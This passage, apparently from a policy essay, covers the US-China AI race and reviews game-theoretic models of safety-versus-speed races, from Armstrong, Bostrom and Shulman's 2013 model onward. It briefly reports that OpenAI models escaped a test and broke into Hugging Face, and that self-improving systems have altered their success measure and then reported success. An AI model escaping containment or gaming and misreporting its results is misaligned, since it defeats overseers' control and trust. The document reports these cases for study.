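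Officials justified the 2022 controls mainly by China's military modernisation and domestic surveillance. Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, had said a few weeks earlier that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. An official could want that lead without believing in AGI. But Observatorio Global UDLAP's *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* traces the early controls partly to a fear that powerful chips would enable rapid gains in AI, and argues that the controls' value depends on how close superintelligence is.

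That argument explains much of the disagreement over the December 2025 licences. If AI improves gradually, selling chips earns money and may keep Chinese customers dependent on American suppliers, though it carries some military risk. If a lead of a few months could soon become permanent, almost no price would justify selling them. Observatorio Global UDLAP favoured the sales because it thought progress had plateaued. The models of 2026 have since disproved that premise.

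### Leading in AI and reaching AGI first

A government that wanted above all to reach AGI first would probably concentrate chips and researchers in one well-guarded project. It would not sell advanced chips to its main rival and would be very reluctant to delay its own best laboratories. A government that wanted to lead in AI generally would care more about customers, factories and technical standards, and could accept some delay to one model.

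The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission came closest to endorsing a race for AGI when it called in November 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" the technology. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examined how such a project might handle ownership, funding and espionage, and concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. If that is true, a faster project without much better security would speed up China's work as well.

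The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is the closest to the commission's proposal. He called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It aims to use AI for scientific research with the government's data and supercomputers, and would produce valuable science even if nobody ever built AGI.

The administration had set out its wider aims in July 2025 in an AI Action Plan entitled *Winning the Race*. The plan's test of success is the size of a country's AI ecosystem: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". A country can meet that test one year and fail it the next, so the race has no finish line, although the title suggests one. The plan called for faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations and more exports of American AI to allies.

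In 2026 the US government also held back American companies. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order asked companies to give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, on terms it called voluntary.

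These interventions are evidence against a policy of reaching AGI first regardless of the consequences, since a delay of nearly three weeks is long for a company whose rivals may be only weeks behind. They are weaker evidence of restraint in research, because a company can keep using a model internally while its public release is delayed. A government that expected AI to become a decisive weapon might also want early access to it and control over who else could use it.

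Official language has become a worse guide to these aims. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents, and gave regulators 60 days to define the new term, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). A later federal report on superintelligence may therefore be about ordinary AI software, such as a program that sorts tax forms. Jiang Yuhao, a Chinese scholar, replied that renaming AI did not address its failure to raise productivity much outside the technology industry.

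Officials have been clearer about whom they are racing than about what they are racing for. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed any moratorium, saying the United States would lose its edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories held accountable but thought it important to stay ahead. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites both statements as proof that the United States wants to contain China, and explains American companies' calls to slow down the same way.

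### What China's government wants

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the *Situational Awareness* chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" that China would have a clear path to being competitive "once the CCP wakes up to AGI". He assumed that Chinese leaders had overlooked AGI and would want the same thing as Americans once they noticed it.

China's leaders have at least noticed the term AGI. In their five-year plan of March 2026, they undertook to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Qian explains that the Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, and that readers could safely take it that way in 2017. The new plan mentions general-purpose models separately, so that reading no longer fits.

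Chinese policy still focuses mainly on the economic use of AI. AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary, and the government's AI agenda for 2026 gives priority to applying the technology. *2026* (Cowhig, 2026), a translator's commentary on China's Ministry of State Security, describes the "AI Plus" initiative as a strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and daily life. More than 500 million Chinese people had used AI applications by the middle of the year. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, contrasts China's interest in practical problems with an American pursuit of AGI that he considers philosophical.

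Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but doesn't organise policy around it. But that interest extends to China's top leaders. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must perceive and act in the physical world, briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi Jinping. Scientists who want AGI have learned to present their research as a contribution to AI Plus, and their ideas about agents and robots reappear in the five-year plan. So some of the money meant to spread the use of AI is probably paying for AGI research.

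Putting AI to wide use can also be a race, as China's armed forces show. Zhang Xicheng (2026), *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, an article in the military's newspaper on competing to be first in AI, compares preparing to use AI in war to a quiz question that goes to whoever answers fastest. Zhang thinks an army that is slightly slow will rarely get a second chance to overtake. Zhang never mentions AGI and writes instead about drones, data links, and officers who use new machines in old ways, but the fear of coming second is as strong as in American speeches about AGI.

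### What Chinese laboratories want

Some Chinese companies have sought AGI for years. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Beijing company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, told the columnist Thorbecke that AGI has been its mission since it was founded in 2019. Zhipu was not among the Chinese projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues found in 2020. Either they missed it, or its mission was less public then than the company now suggests. They also looked for an AGI project at Alibaba and found none, but its chief executive, Wu Yongming, now talks about AI that improves itself beyond what people have taught it.

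Many American researchers expect such improvement to come from software, through a loop where each AI writes the code for its successor. Chinese researchers more often include the physical world in the loop. Zhang Peng describes a version in which engineers first build a "brain" that handles language and images and can predict what will happen around it. They then connect it to tools or a robot body and use the results of its actions to train it further. For example, a warehouse robot that drops a box would produce data that its makers could not have collected from the internet.

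This loop would probably be slower than one made of software, because a robot cannot pick up boxes a million times faster than a person. But it suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips. Qian thinks the chip shortage, government priorities and sincere belief have all shaped the idea. If so, American chip controls may have encouraged China to look for a different route to AGI instead of giving up on it. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a city where developers expect data from all kinds of human activity to help produce AGI, so wide use of AI and the pursuit of AGI are parts of the same plan.

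Chinese laboratories are also working on the software route, though often without using the American term "recursive self-improvement". MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute had earlier announced a system that discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither used the term. By November other Chinese laboratories were using it, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

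Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI starts building itself") found in July that every public example of AI building itself, Chinese or American, still needed people for important steps. Ma Xingjun, of Fudan University and the Shanghai institute, has seen such systems change the measure of success and then report success. Zhang Jing (2026), in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？*, quotes him as saying that talk of an AI apocalypse is exaggerated but useful as a signal that safety has to keep up.

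### Beijing's warning about an intelligence explosion

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The warning is surprising because the Chinese government is said to see AI as a tool for factories.

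The article may mean less than it appears to. The Chinese term can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and some readers took the article as the journal's own opinion, not a change of policy. *Qiushi* also did not call for a slowdown. In July its website had discussed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), which asks who should take the blame if AI escapes control, concluded that countries should govern AI faster but must not refuse to develop it.

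The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, took a similar position in September. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that he listed six main risks, including a threat to the security of China's political regime, while Beijing rejected American calls to slow down. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Chinese leaders worry less about rogue machines than about people using AI to tear society apart.

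So Beijing has acknowledged the idea behind the race for AGI without adopting the race as policy. A government that believes in an intelligence explosion could conclude that it must get there first, or that nobody should get there. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for the latter in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry". His argument came from an interview with the Party's main newspaper, so this view also has a place in official debate.

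### How far apart the models are

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, the most recent broad measure, put the best Chinese models 2.7 percent behind the best American ones in overall performance, Qi reports. The two countries' leading models had traded places on various rankings since early 2025. JPMorgan's analysts judged that Chinese models released in the summer of 2026, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, had come close to the best American models and were much cheaper to run, but that the United States still led.

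The same gap in test scores can mean a short or a long delay, depending on how fast the best score is rising. Suppose the American model solves 900 problems out of 1,000 and the Chinese one solves 876, which is 2.7 percent fewer. If the best score rises by eight problems a month, the Chinese model is three months behind. If it rises by only two a month because the test is nearly exhausted, the Chinese model is a year behind. The 2.7 percent figure shows that the two countries' public models perform similarly on the tests, but it doesn't show how long China would need to match the next American model.

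Public rankings probably understate the American lead, because companies also have models they have not released. The Hugging Face incident involved one that OpenAI was testing. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* quotes Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, as saying that the gap "may not have narrowed". He was warning his own industry against overconfidence, so he had little reason to flatter the Americans. A lag of months rather than years fits most of this evidence, though it could be longer in automating AI research, where computing power matters most.

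### The dispute over copied models

Americans and Chinese disagree about why the gap is so small. The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. To distil a model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to respond in the same way. The developer gets some of the benefit of the original's expensive training for the price of the questions, without seeing its code.

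Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), an American official described it as Washington's main explanation for the shrinking gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

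The narrower claim is more plausible. The World Economic Forum (2025) credits design in part for the success of DeepSeek-V3, which beat Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on common tests in 2024. The model uses only some of its network for each piece of text, which saves computing, and compresses what it has to remember. Copying answers would not have supplied those methods, but it could have supplied good training data, and nobody outside the companies can measure how much. If American companies block distillation and Chinese models still keep pace, Washington's explanation will look weak.

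### What the gap does to incentives

China's lag of a few months gives an American company some room for caution, but competition from other American companies reduces that room. Companies and officials usually cite China as their reason for not stopping, yet a company that paused would probably lose first place to another American one. *Huxiu* observed in July that no leading company had slowed its research alone in response to the risks.

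The gap gives Washington a reason to slow China's progress as well as speed up its own. Chip controls seem to matter. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 article in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips. Safety rules probably matter much less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that their effect on the race is so small that "even the sign is uncertain".

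A follower has different incentives. If Chinese companies can reproduce an American advance six months later at a fraction of the cost, and Chinese factories can do without it for those six months, following makes sense. Developers can also win users without having the best model by giving their models away, as many Chinese developers do. Askell and colleagues expected a perpetual race to work this way.

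But following six months behind would be a poor strategy if self-improving AI made the leader's advantage grow, and it makes less sense for Chinese leaders the more they expect this. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, said in December 2025 that he was glad China did not seem convinced of AGI's importance, but he worried that a country that comes to the idea late has to pay more to catch up, so "dangerous outcomes are very possible". American controls add to the pressure, since they would leave China with fewer chips when it most wanted them.

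### Who is racing whom

Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, cited in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, count five separate AI races between the United States and China alone. Only a few competitors anywhere are openly racing for AGI, most clearly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and their closest rivals are one another. They compete for customers from month to month, but several of their leaders also expect AGI or superintelligence within a few years and have spent accordingly. People who predicted in 2019 that there would be a race were right about companies.

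The US government is racing China for the lead in AI as a whole, including chips, markets and weapons. The Chinese government wants to use AI throughout the country's economy and armed forces, and to depend less on American technology. Several Chinese laboratories are trying to build AGI, with growing official interest, but they have far less computing power than their American rivals and do not all define AGI the same way. There is still no public record of a state programme in either country whose main purpose is to reach AGI before the other.

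The race between companies and the race between governments now intensify each other. American laboratories cite China when they ask for chip controls, and Chinese commentators cite those requests as evidence that talk of safety is a way to keep China behind. Trump and Xi agreed in November to work on joint guardrails for AI, but their governments went into those talks with this suspicion unresolved.

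## The 2013 model of teams that trade safety for speed

Racing is dangerous only if it makes the racers less careful, and a company in a hurry could still take every precaution. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman calculated how much safety competing teams would give up for speed. They published it at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in October 2013 and in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016. Researchers still use and extend their model, although it is very simple and uses no data about real laboratories.

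### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which represents its talent, money and equipment. The value of c is random, between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.

A team's score is its capability, c, minus its safety level, s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers never finish their systems, so their precautions don't affect the risk.

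A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that gives up all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If µ is 1, this is just enough for the weakest possible team to match the strongest possible team taking every precaution. If µ is 10, giving up all precautions closes only a tenth of that gap.

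### When nobody knows who is strong

In one version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their staff and funding but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. All the teams face the same choice, so in equilibrium they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

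If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team on average, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so winning instead of losing gains it es. The expected gain is therefore ε × es/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI's probability of failure rises by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n.

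The team does better to cut while the gain is larger than the loss. The two are equal when es/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ/(en), or 1 if µ/(en) is more than 1.

The gain from cutting precautions depends on s because winning is worth more when the winner's AI is likely to work. Careful teams therefore gain the most by cutting precautions, while a team that has already given up most of them would gain little by giving up more, so teams usually stop before s reaches zero.

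When there are two teams and µ and e both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Each team then has a 25 percent chance of ending up with a working AI of its own, compared with 50 percent if both had taken every precaution. Like the hockey players without helmets, each team acts in its own interest, and both end up worse off.

### When teams can see one another

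If everybody knows every capability, the strongest team can always win, and what matters is how careful it can afford to be. Suppose it leads the second team by d and chooses a safety level of s. To overtake it, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to just below s − d, and would then win an AI that works with roughly that probability. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s − d is more than (1 − e)s, or in other words if es is more than d. The highest level of safety at which the leader can still keep its rival from overtaking is

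s = d/e, or 1 if d/e is more than 1.

A lead of 0.2 with an enmity of 1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, so if the team wins, the risk of disaster is 80 percent. With an enmity of 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.4. A lead at least as large as the enmity allows complete safety.

The average risk therefore depends on how far ahead the best team usually is. With µ = 1, the average gap between the best two teams is one third if there are two teams and one sixth if there are five. When e is 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so the risk of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. The general formula, for µ no greater than e, is

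risk = 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)).

If µ is greater than e, some leads are larger than the leader needs for complete safety, and the surplus does not reduce the risk. The formula then needs an extra term, (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ). For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the first part gives 33 percent and the extra term adds 8, for a total of 42 percent after rounding.

In the remaining case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. The same balance of gain and loss gives

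s = c/(e(n − 1) + 1), or 1 if that is less.

Strong teams can expect to win without much risk, so they are careful, and weak teams gamble. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2. The stronger team still wins. If µ is 1, the winner's average capability is two thirds, so its average safety is one third and the risk is 67 percent. As long as no team is strong enough to choose complete safety, the general formula is

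risk = 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(e(n − 1) + 1)).

Each row of the table after the first changes one thing about the race in the first row.

| Race | No information | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ of 2 instead of 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

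In all three versions of the model, the most capable team wins, just as it would if every team took full precautions, so cutting safety raises the risk without changing which team wins.

### What raises and lowers the risk

The risk falls as capability becomes more important. When µ is close to 0, capability hardly matters, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought that people could do little about µ because it depends mostly on the technology. They suggested only steering research towards approaches in which a team gains little by taking risks.

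Lower enmity also reduces the risk, but how much depends on what the teams know. For two teams, halving enmity removes the risk entirely if they have no information, but only reduces it from 67 to 56 percent if each knows just its own capability. By the model's formula, the risk in the second case stays above 33 percent however small the enmity becomes. A team that hardly minds losing would still rather not lose to a weaker team that is taking bigger risks, so it takes some risk itself. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the risk shrinks towards zero as enmity does.

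Armstrong and colleagues concluded that "friendly teams make friendly AIs" and recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Their formulas suggest that friendliness is much more effective when teams also know how strong the others are.

More teams usually mean more danger, since the leader is likely to have a closer rival. More teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks with safety, and a larger field is more likely to contain a strong team that can win while being careful. With enmity e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. But at that level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only when µ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already down to about 5 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favoured mergers, and noted that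 splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams did not remember one another's capabilities.

Surprisingly, in every row of the table, the teams are safest when they know nothing. A team with no information can't tell whether cutting a precaution would change who wins, and often it would not. A team that sees a rival just behind it knows that the rival could overtake it by cutting precautions slightly, so it has to cut some itself to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning harm that comes from true knowledge.

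Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when enmity is low, as the third row shows. Armstrong and colleagues describe private knowledge as safer at full enmity, though by their formulas the two are equally dangerous until µ passes 1. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 10, the risk is 1.3 percent with private knowledge and 9.7 percent with public. Every team has to be weak for the risk to be high under private knowledge, while the best two only have to be close under public knowledge.

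Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested that teams share information when skill and enmity both matter little, and keep it secret when either matters more. They admitted that secrecy could hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach. AI companies now know more about each other's strength than they did in 2013 because they can compare released models on public rankings, although part of that strength remains hidden in unreleased models.

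### One prize and a certain winner

The finding on enmity depends on a single prize, because e is the difference for a team between winning that prize and seeing a rival win it. In a perpetual race, a company that comes second keeps some of its customers and can try again next year, so e is lower. More enmity still raises the risk, but the highest risks in the table apply only to a race in which coming second is as bad as a disaster.

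Companies could also make the prize smaller. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added to the model a promise by every team to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. The promise works like a reduction in enmity. If each team valued those causes as highly as its own profits, a promise to give away half would reduce e from 1 to 0.5. With two teams, µ = 1 and public knowledge, the risk would fall from 67 to 42 percent.

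The information finding also depends on the highest score being certain to win the prize. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object that research involves luck, so a slightly weaker team may win. When they allowed for luck, ignorance remained the safest condition, but public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only if small leads usually decided the race.

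Emery-Xu and colleagues also point out that models like theirs rest on the assumption that everyone enters the race. Most countries have never tried to build nuclear weapons, and a weak AI team may likewise decide that the race isn't worth joining. The finding on the number of teams therefore applies only to teams already in the race. It also rests on the assumption that the losers are harmless. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that if each extra laboratory adds its own danger, individual laboratories may slow down as their number grows, even while total risk rises. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, come closer to the 2013 result, since in their model dividing the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed.

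### A single decision and no referee

Armstrong and colleagues describe teams reducing their safety little by little in response to one another, but their equations cover only the end of that process. Each team chooses once, so nobody can punish a rival for cutting safety or reward it for holding back. This limitation matters most for the finding about information. In a longer race, a team may hold back because it knows its rivals would notice a cut and respond with their own. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that hidden capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain, which is a strong reason not to treat the 2013 result as general advice to keep secrets.

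Because each team chooses its level of safety only once, the model also leaves out teams that start carelessly and become more careful when their systems begin to look dangerous. Allowing for such teams would lower the risk in every version of the model, if the signs of danger appeared early enough.

The model also has no regulator. A regulator that enforced a minimum safety level of 0.9 would keep the risk at or below 10 percent, regardless of the enmity, the number of teams or the information. The lack of one affects all four findings, because enmity and a large number of teams can do great harm only if nothing stops teams from cutting safety as much as they like.

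The teams have reason to want such a rule. With five teams, full enmity, µ = 1 and no information, each team has a 4 percent chance of building a working AI. If a regulator enforced complete safety, that chance would rise to 20 percent. A leader that knew the size of its lead would also gain, since it would still win and its AI would be certain to work. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements that would move teams away from the equilibrium but do not model who would enforce them. *To regulate or not* (2019) examines when unsafe behaviour is likely to emerge in a race of many rounds.

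### What safety costs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the 2013 model, among other work, for the assumption that racing means sacrificing some safety. The model only weakly supports this assumption because Armstrong and colleagues built the trade-off into the score, c − s. They worked out how much safety self-interested teams would give up if precautions slowed them down.

Precautions often slow companies down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company that delays a release for more tests and risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. But competition does not always reduce safety, partly because some safety work also makes a product more reliable and a company may have to pay for the harm it causes (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026).

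The finding on capability depends on how much safety lowers a team's score, because µ matters only relative to that loss. If complete safety took half a point off the score instead of a whole point, the effect would be mathematically equivalent to doubling µ. For two teams with full enmity, this is the difference between the first and last rows of the table. The risk would fall from 67 to 33 percent with private knowledge, from 67 to 42 percent with public knowledge, and from 50 percent to zero with no information. Armstrong and colleagues thought there was little anyone could do about µ, but finding faster ways to test or control AI has the same effect as raising it.

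The model is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that any team can have complete safety if it accepts a lower score. If nobody yet knows how to control a very capable AI, even the most careful team faces some risk, and no team can achieve the zeros in the table.

### Teams that know the danger

Every team in the model knows exactly how likely its choices are to cause a disaster. Suppose instead that two teams with full enmity, µ = 1 and no information both think the danger is half what it really is. Cutting a precaution seems to add only half as much risk as it does, and winning seems more valuable at any given level of safety. In equilibrium, both teams drop every precaution, which makes disaster certain, though each believes the chance is 50%.

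The finding about information therefore applies only to knowledge of who is ahead. Better knowledge of the danger makes this race safer. A laboratory that published evidence of a serious flaw in its system could reduce the risk, even if doing so also revealed how advanced the system was.

But even two teams that understand the odds perfectly still race in the basic example, and they accept a 50 percent risk of disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that a catastrophe shared by everyone does not affect any competitor's decision. It does affect decisions in the 2013 model, because a team that takes more care makes its own victory worth more. But each team counts only its own loss, so if a disaster would also harm millions of people outside the race, the precautions that are best for the team are too weak for everyone else.

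## Later models of the race and exercises with human players

In the 2013 model, every team is in the race. The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri asked in 2019 which teams would enter, since a team has to pay for its research even if it loses. Other researchers have added repeated rounds, regulators and the option of waiting, and a few have run exercises in which people play the teams.

### Who enters the race

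In Naudé and Dimitri's model, each team chooses how much effort, x, to put into research. Its chance of reaching AGI first is

chance of winning = a·x ÷ (b + x + rivals' effort)

The number a is the best chance a team could ever have with its technology, and b measures how hard the research is. The prize is worth 1, and each unit of effort costs c. The team wants the highest possible chance of winning, but won't spend more than it expects to win.

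Each unit of effort adds a ÷ (b + everyone's effort) to a team's chance of success and costs c, so the team breaks even when everyone's effort totals a/c − b. Naudé and Dimitri call this number the team's competition coefficient. If a = 0.5, c = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the coefficient is 0.8. The team puts in 0.8 units of effort at a cost of 0.4 and succeeds with probability 0.4. A rival with the same b and c but an a of 0.4 has a coefficient of 0.6. Total effort already exceeds that, so the rival would lose money by entering. Only the team with the highest coefficient enters, unless several tie for the highest.

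By 2026 at least four companies were openly racing. One possible explanation under the model is that the strongest team may want profit more than victory. In the example, it would then put in only 0.16 units. The weaker team would enter the race with 0.44 units and have a 22 percent chance of winning, compared with 10 percent for the strongest team.

The other is a second prize, a reward for AI that falls short of AGI. Suppose such AI is worth 0.2 and the strongest team's best chance of building it is 0.5. If that team again wants victory most, its effort rises from 0.8 to 1, and its chance of reaching AGI rises from 40 to about 42 percent. Chatbot sales have since become such a prize. Naudé and Dimitri concluded that second prizes make public control more urgent. They still wanted governments to offer some, because a government that buys AI can attach conditions.

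Naudé and Dimitri also proposed taxing AGI, at a higher rate the more dangerous it was. In their example, a 50 percent tax on the prize would cut both the team's effort and its chance of success to 0.3. But their model has no variable for safety, meaning whether an AGI does what its designers intend. Effort affects only whether anyone invents AGI, so the tax reduces danger only by making AGI less likely. A government would also struggle to collect a tax on an AGI that nobody controlled. Naudé and Dimitri took from the 2013 model the idea that teams are more careful when there are fewer of them.

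### When regulation helps and when it does harm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2019) models a race of many rounds between two developers, whose main choice is whether to take safety precautions. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one saves the money and moves at a higher speed, s. Products bring in some income each round, and whoever finishes first takes a large final prize. A developer that always skips precautions has a probability p of a setback that wipes out all its earnings, and one that skips them half the time has half that risk. A regulator may also catch an unsafe developer, which then loses that round's income.

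Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers who tended to copy whoever was earning more, rather than assuming that developers calculate perfectly. Some always played safe, some never did, and some began safely and then copied their rival's last move.

When the finish is near, the final prize outweighs everything else. Suppose cutting corners makes a developer 50 percent faster, so s = 1.5. Two careful developers get half the prize each, on average. Two careless ones also get half each, but 1.5 times as fast, and each keeps it with probability 1 − p. The pair does better by being careless if 1.5 × (1 − p) is more than 1, which means p is below 33 percent. For any s, the threshold is 1 − 1/s.

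Careful behaviour spreads by itself only when the risk, p, is much higher. A careful developer wins half a prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. A careless developer wins a whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one. That is three times as much in total, and the careless developer wins it s times as fast. Caution therefore spreads only if 3s(1 − p) is less than 1, so the second threshold is 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent here.

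| Chance of a setback | What developers come to do | What would earn them more | Effect of a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cut corners | Cutting corners | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Cut corners | Taking care | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Take care | Taking care | Little or none |

Adding developers widens the middle range, because a careless developer is more likely to win in a larger field. The top range then disappears, so regulation is useful even when the risk is very high.

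When the race is long, developers can be too cautious. In one example, the prize is 10,000 but takes a million rounds to reach, so it adds only 0.01 a round, while the two developers share an income of 4 a round. In long races like this, caution spreads even in some cases where the risk is so low that developers would earn more without it. Han and colleagues suggest that governments should encourage risk-taking in those cases, for instance by monitoring less.

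These thresholds depend on what counts as harm. In the main version of the model, a developer that has a setback loses its earnings, but the setback harms no one else. An extension spreads the damage among the racers but not to bystanders. At a 20 percent risk, a safety rule would lower developers' earnings, but that is a weak objection to the rule if a setback could also kill people outside the race. The model is more useful for showing that the case for regulation depends on how near the finish is, which is where forecasts of AGI differ most.

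### When a state that is behind gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, added the option of waiting. Two states move at uncertain speed through three levels of knowledge about a dangerous technology, which is completely safe at the third level. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses, and −1 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity, as in the 2013 model.

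Suppose a state that is behind in the race is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 10 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and an 80 percent chance of losing anyway. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −e, where e is the state's enmity toward its rival. Deploying is then worth −0.1 − 0.8e on average and waiting is worth −e, so the state gambles if its enmity is above 0.5. If better technology gave it a 30 percent chance of winning at the same risk of disaster, that threshold would fall to 0.25. The state waits if it is too far behind to have a real chance of winning, or if it doesn't much mind its rival's success.

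Catching up can therefore make such a state more careful, because once it understands the technology better, it can deploy something just as powerful at less risk. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, the chance that an attempt causes a disaster falls from 11 to 1 percent. The leader may also become more careful, since it sometimes deploys early to end the race before its desperate rival causes a disaster. When enmity is low or the follower is weak, however, the race becomes more dangerous as the gap closes.

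This makes American chip controls harder to judge. They could leave China so far behind that gambling would be pointless, or just far enough behind to make it tempting. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results as general advice to widen or narrow such gaps. They think reducing enmity, which never increases the risk in their model, may be better.

The other surprising result is that making a technology safer can increase the total danger. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful versions whenever the risk is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind holds back. Above 20 percent, the leader waits too, and if its rival catches up, both use the weaker version. Reducing the risk from just above 17 percent to just below it would therefore increase the total danger, because the state that is behind would also deploy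 its most powerful version. Further safety improvements would reduce the total danger, because both states would already be deploying.

Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and suggest autonomous weapons as a possible case. Armed forces have held back from fully autonomous weapons partly for fear of terrible mistakes, and partial improvements might persuade them to go ahead. But when the model has several stable outcomes, the calculations use the least dangerous one, so real rivals could end up in more danger. The model also depends on the assumption, which Armstrong and his co-authors made in 2013, that there is a trade-off between safety and performance.

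### The suicide region

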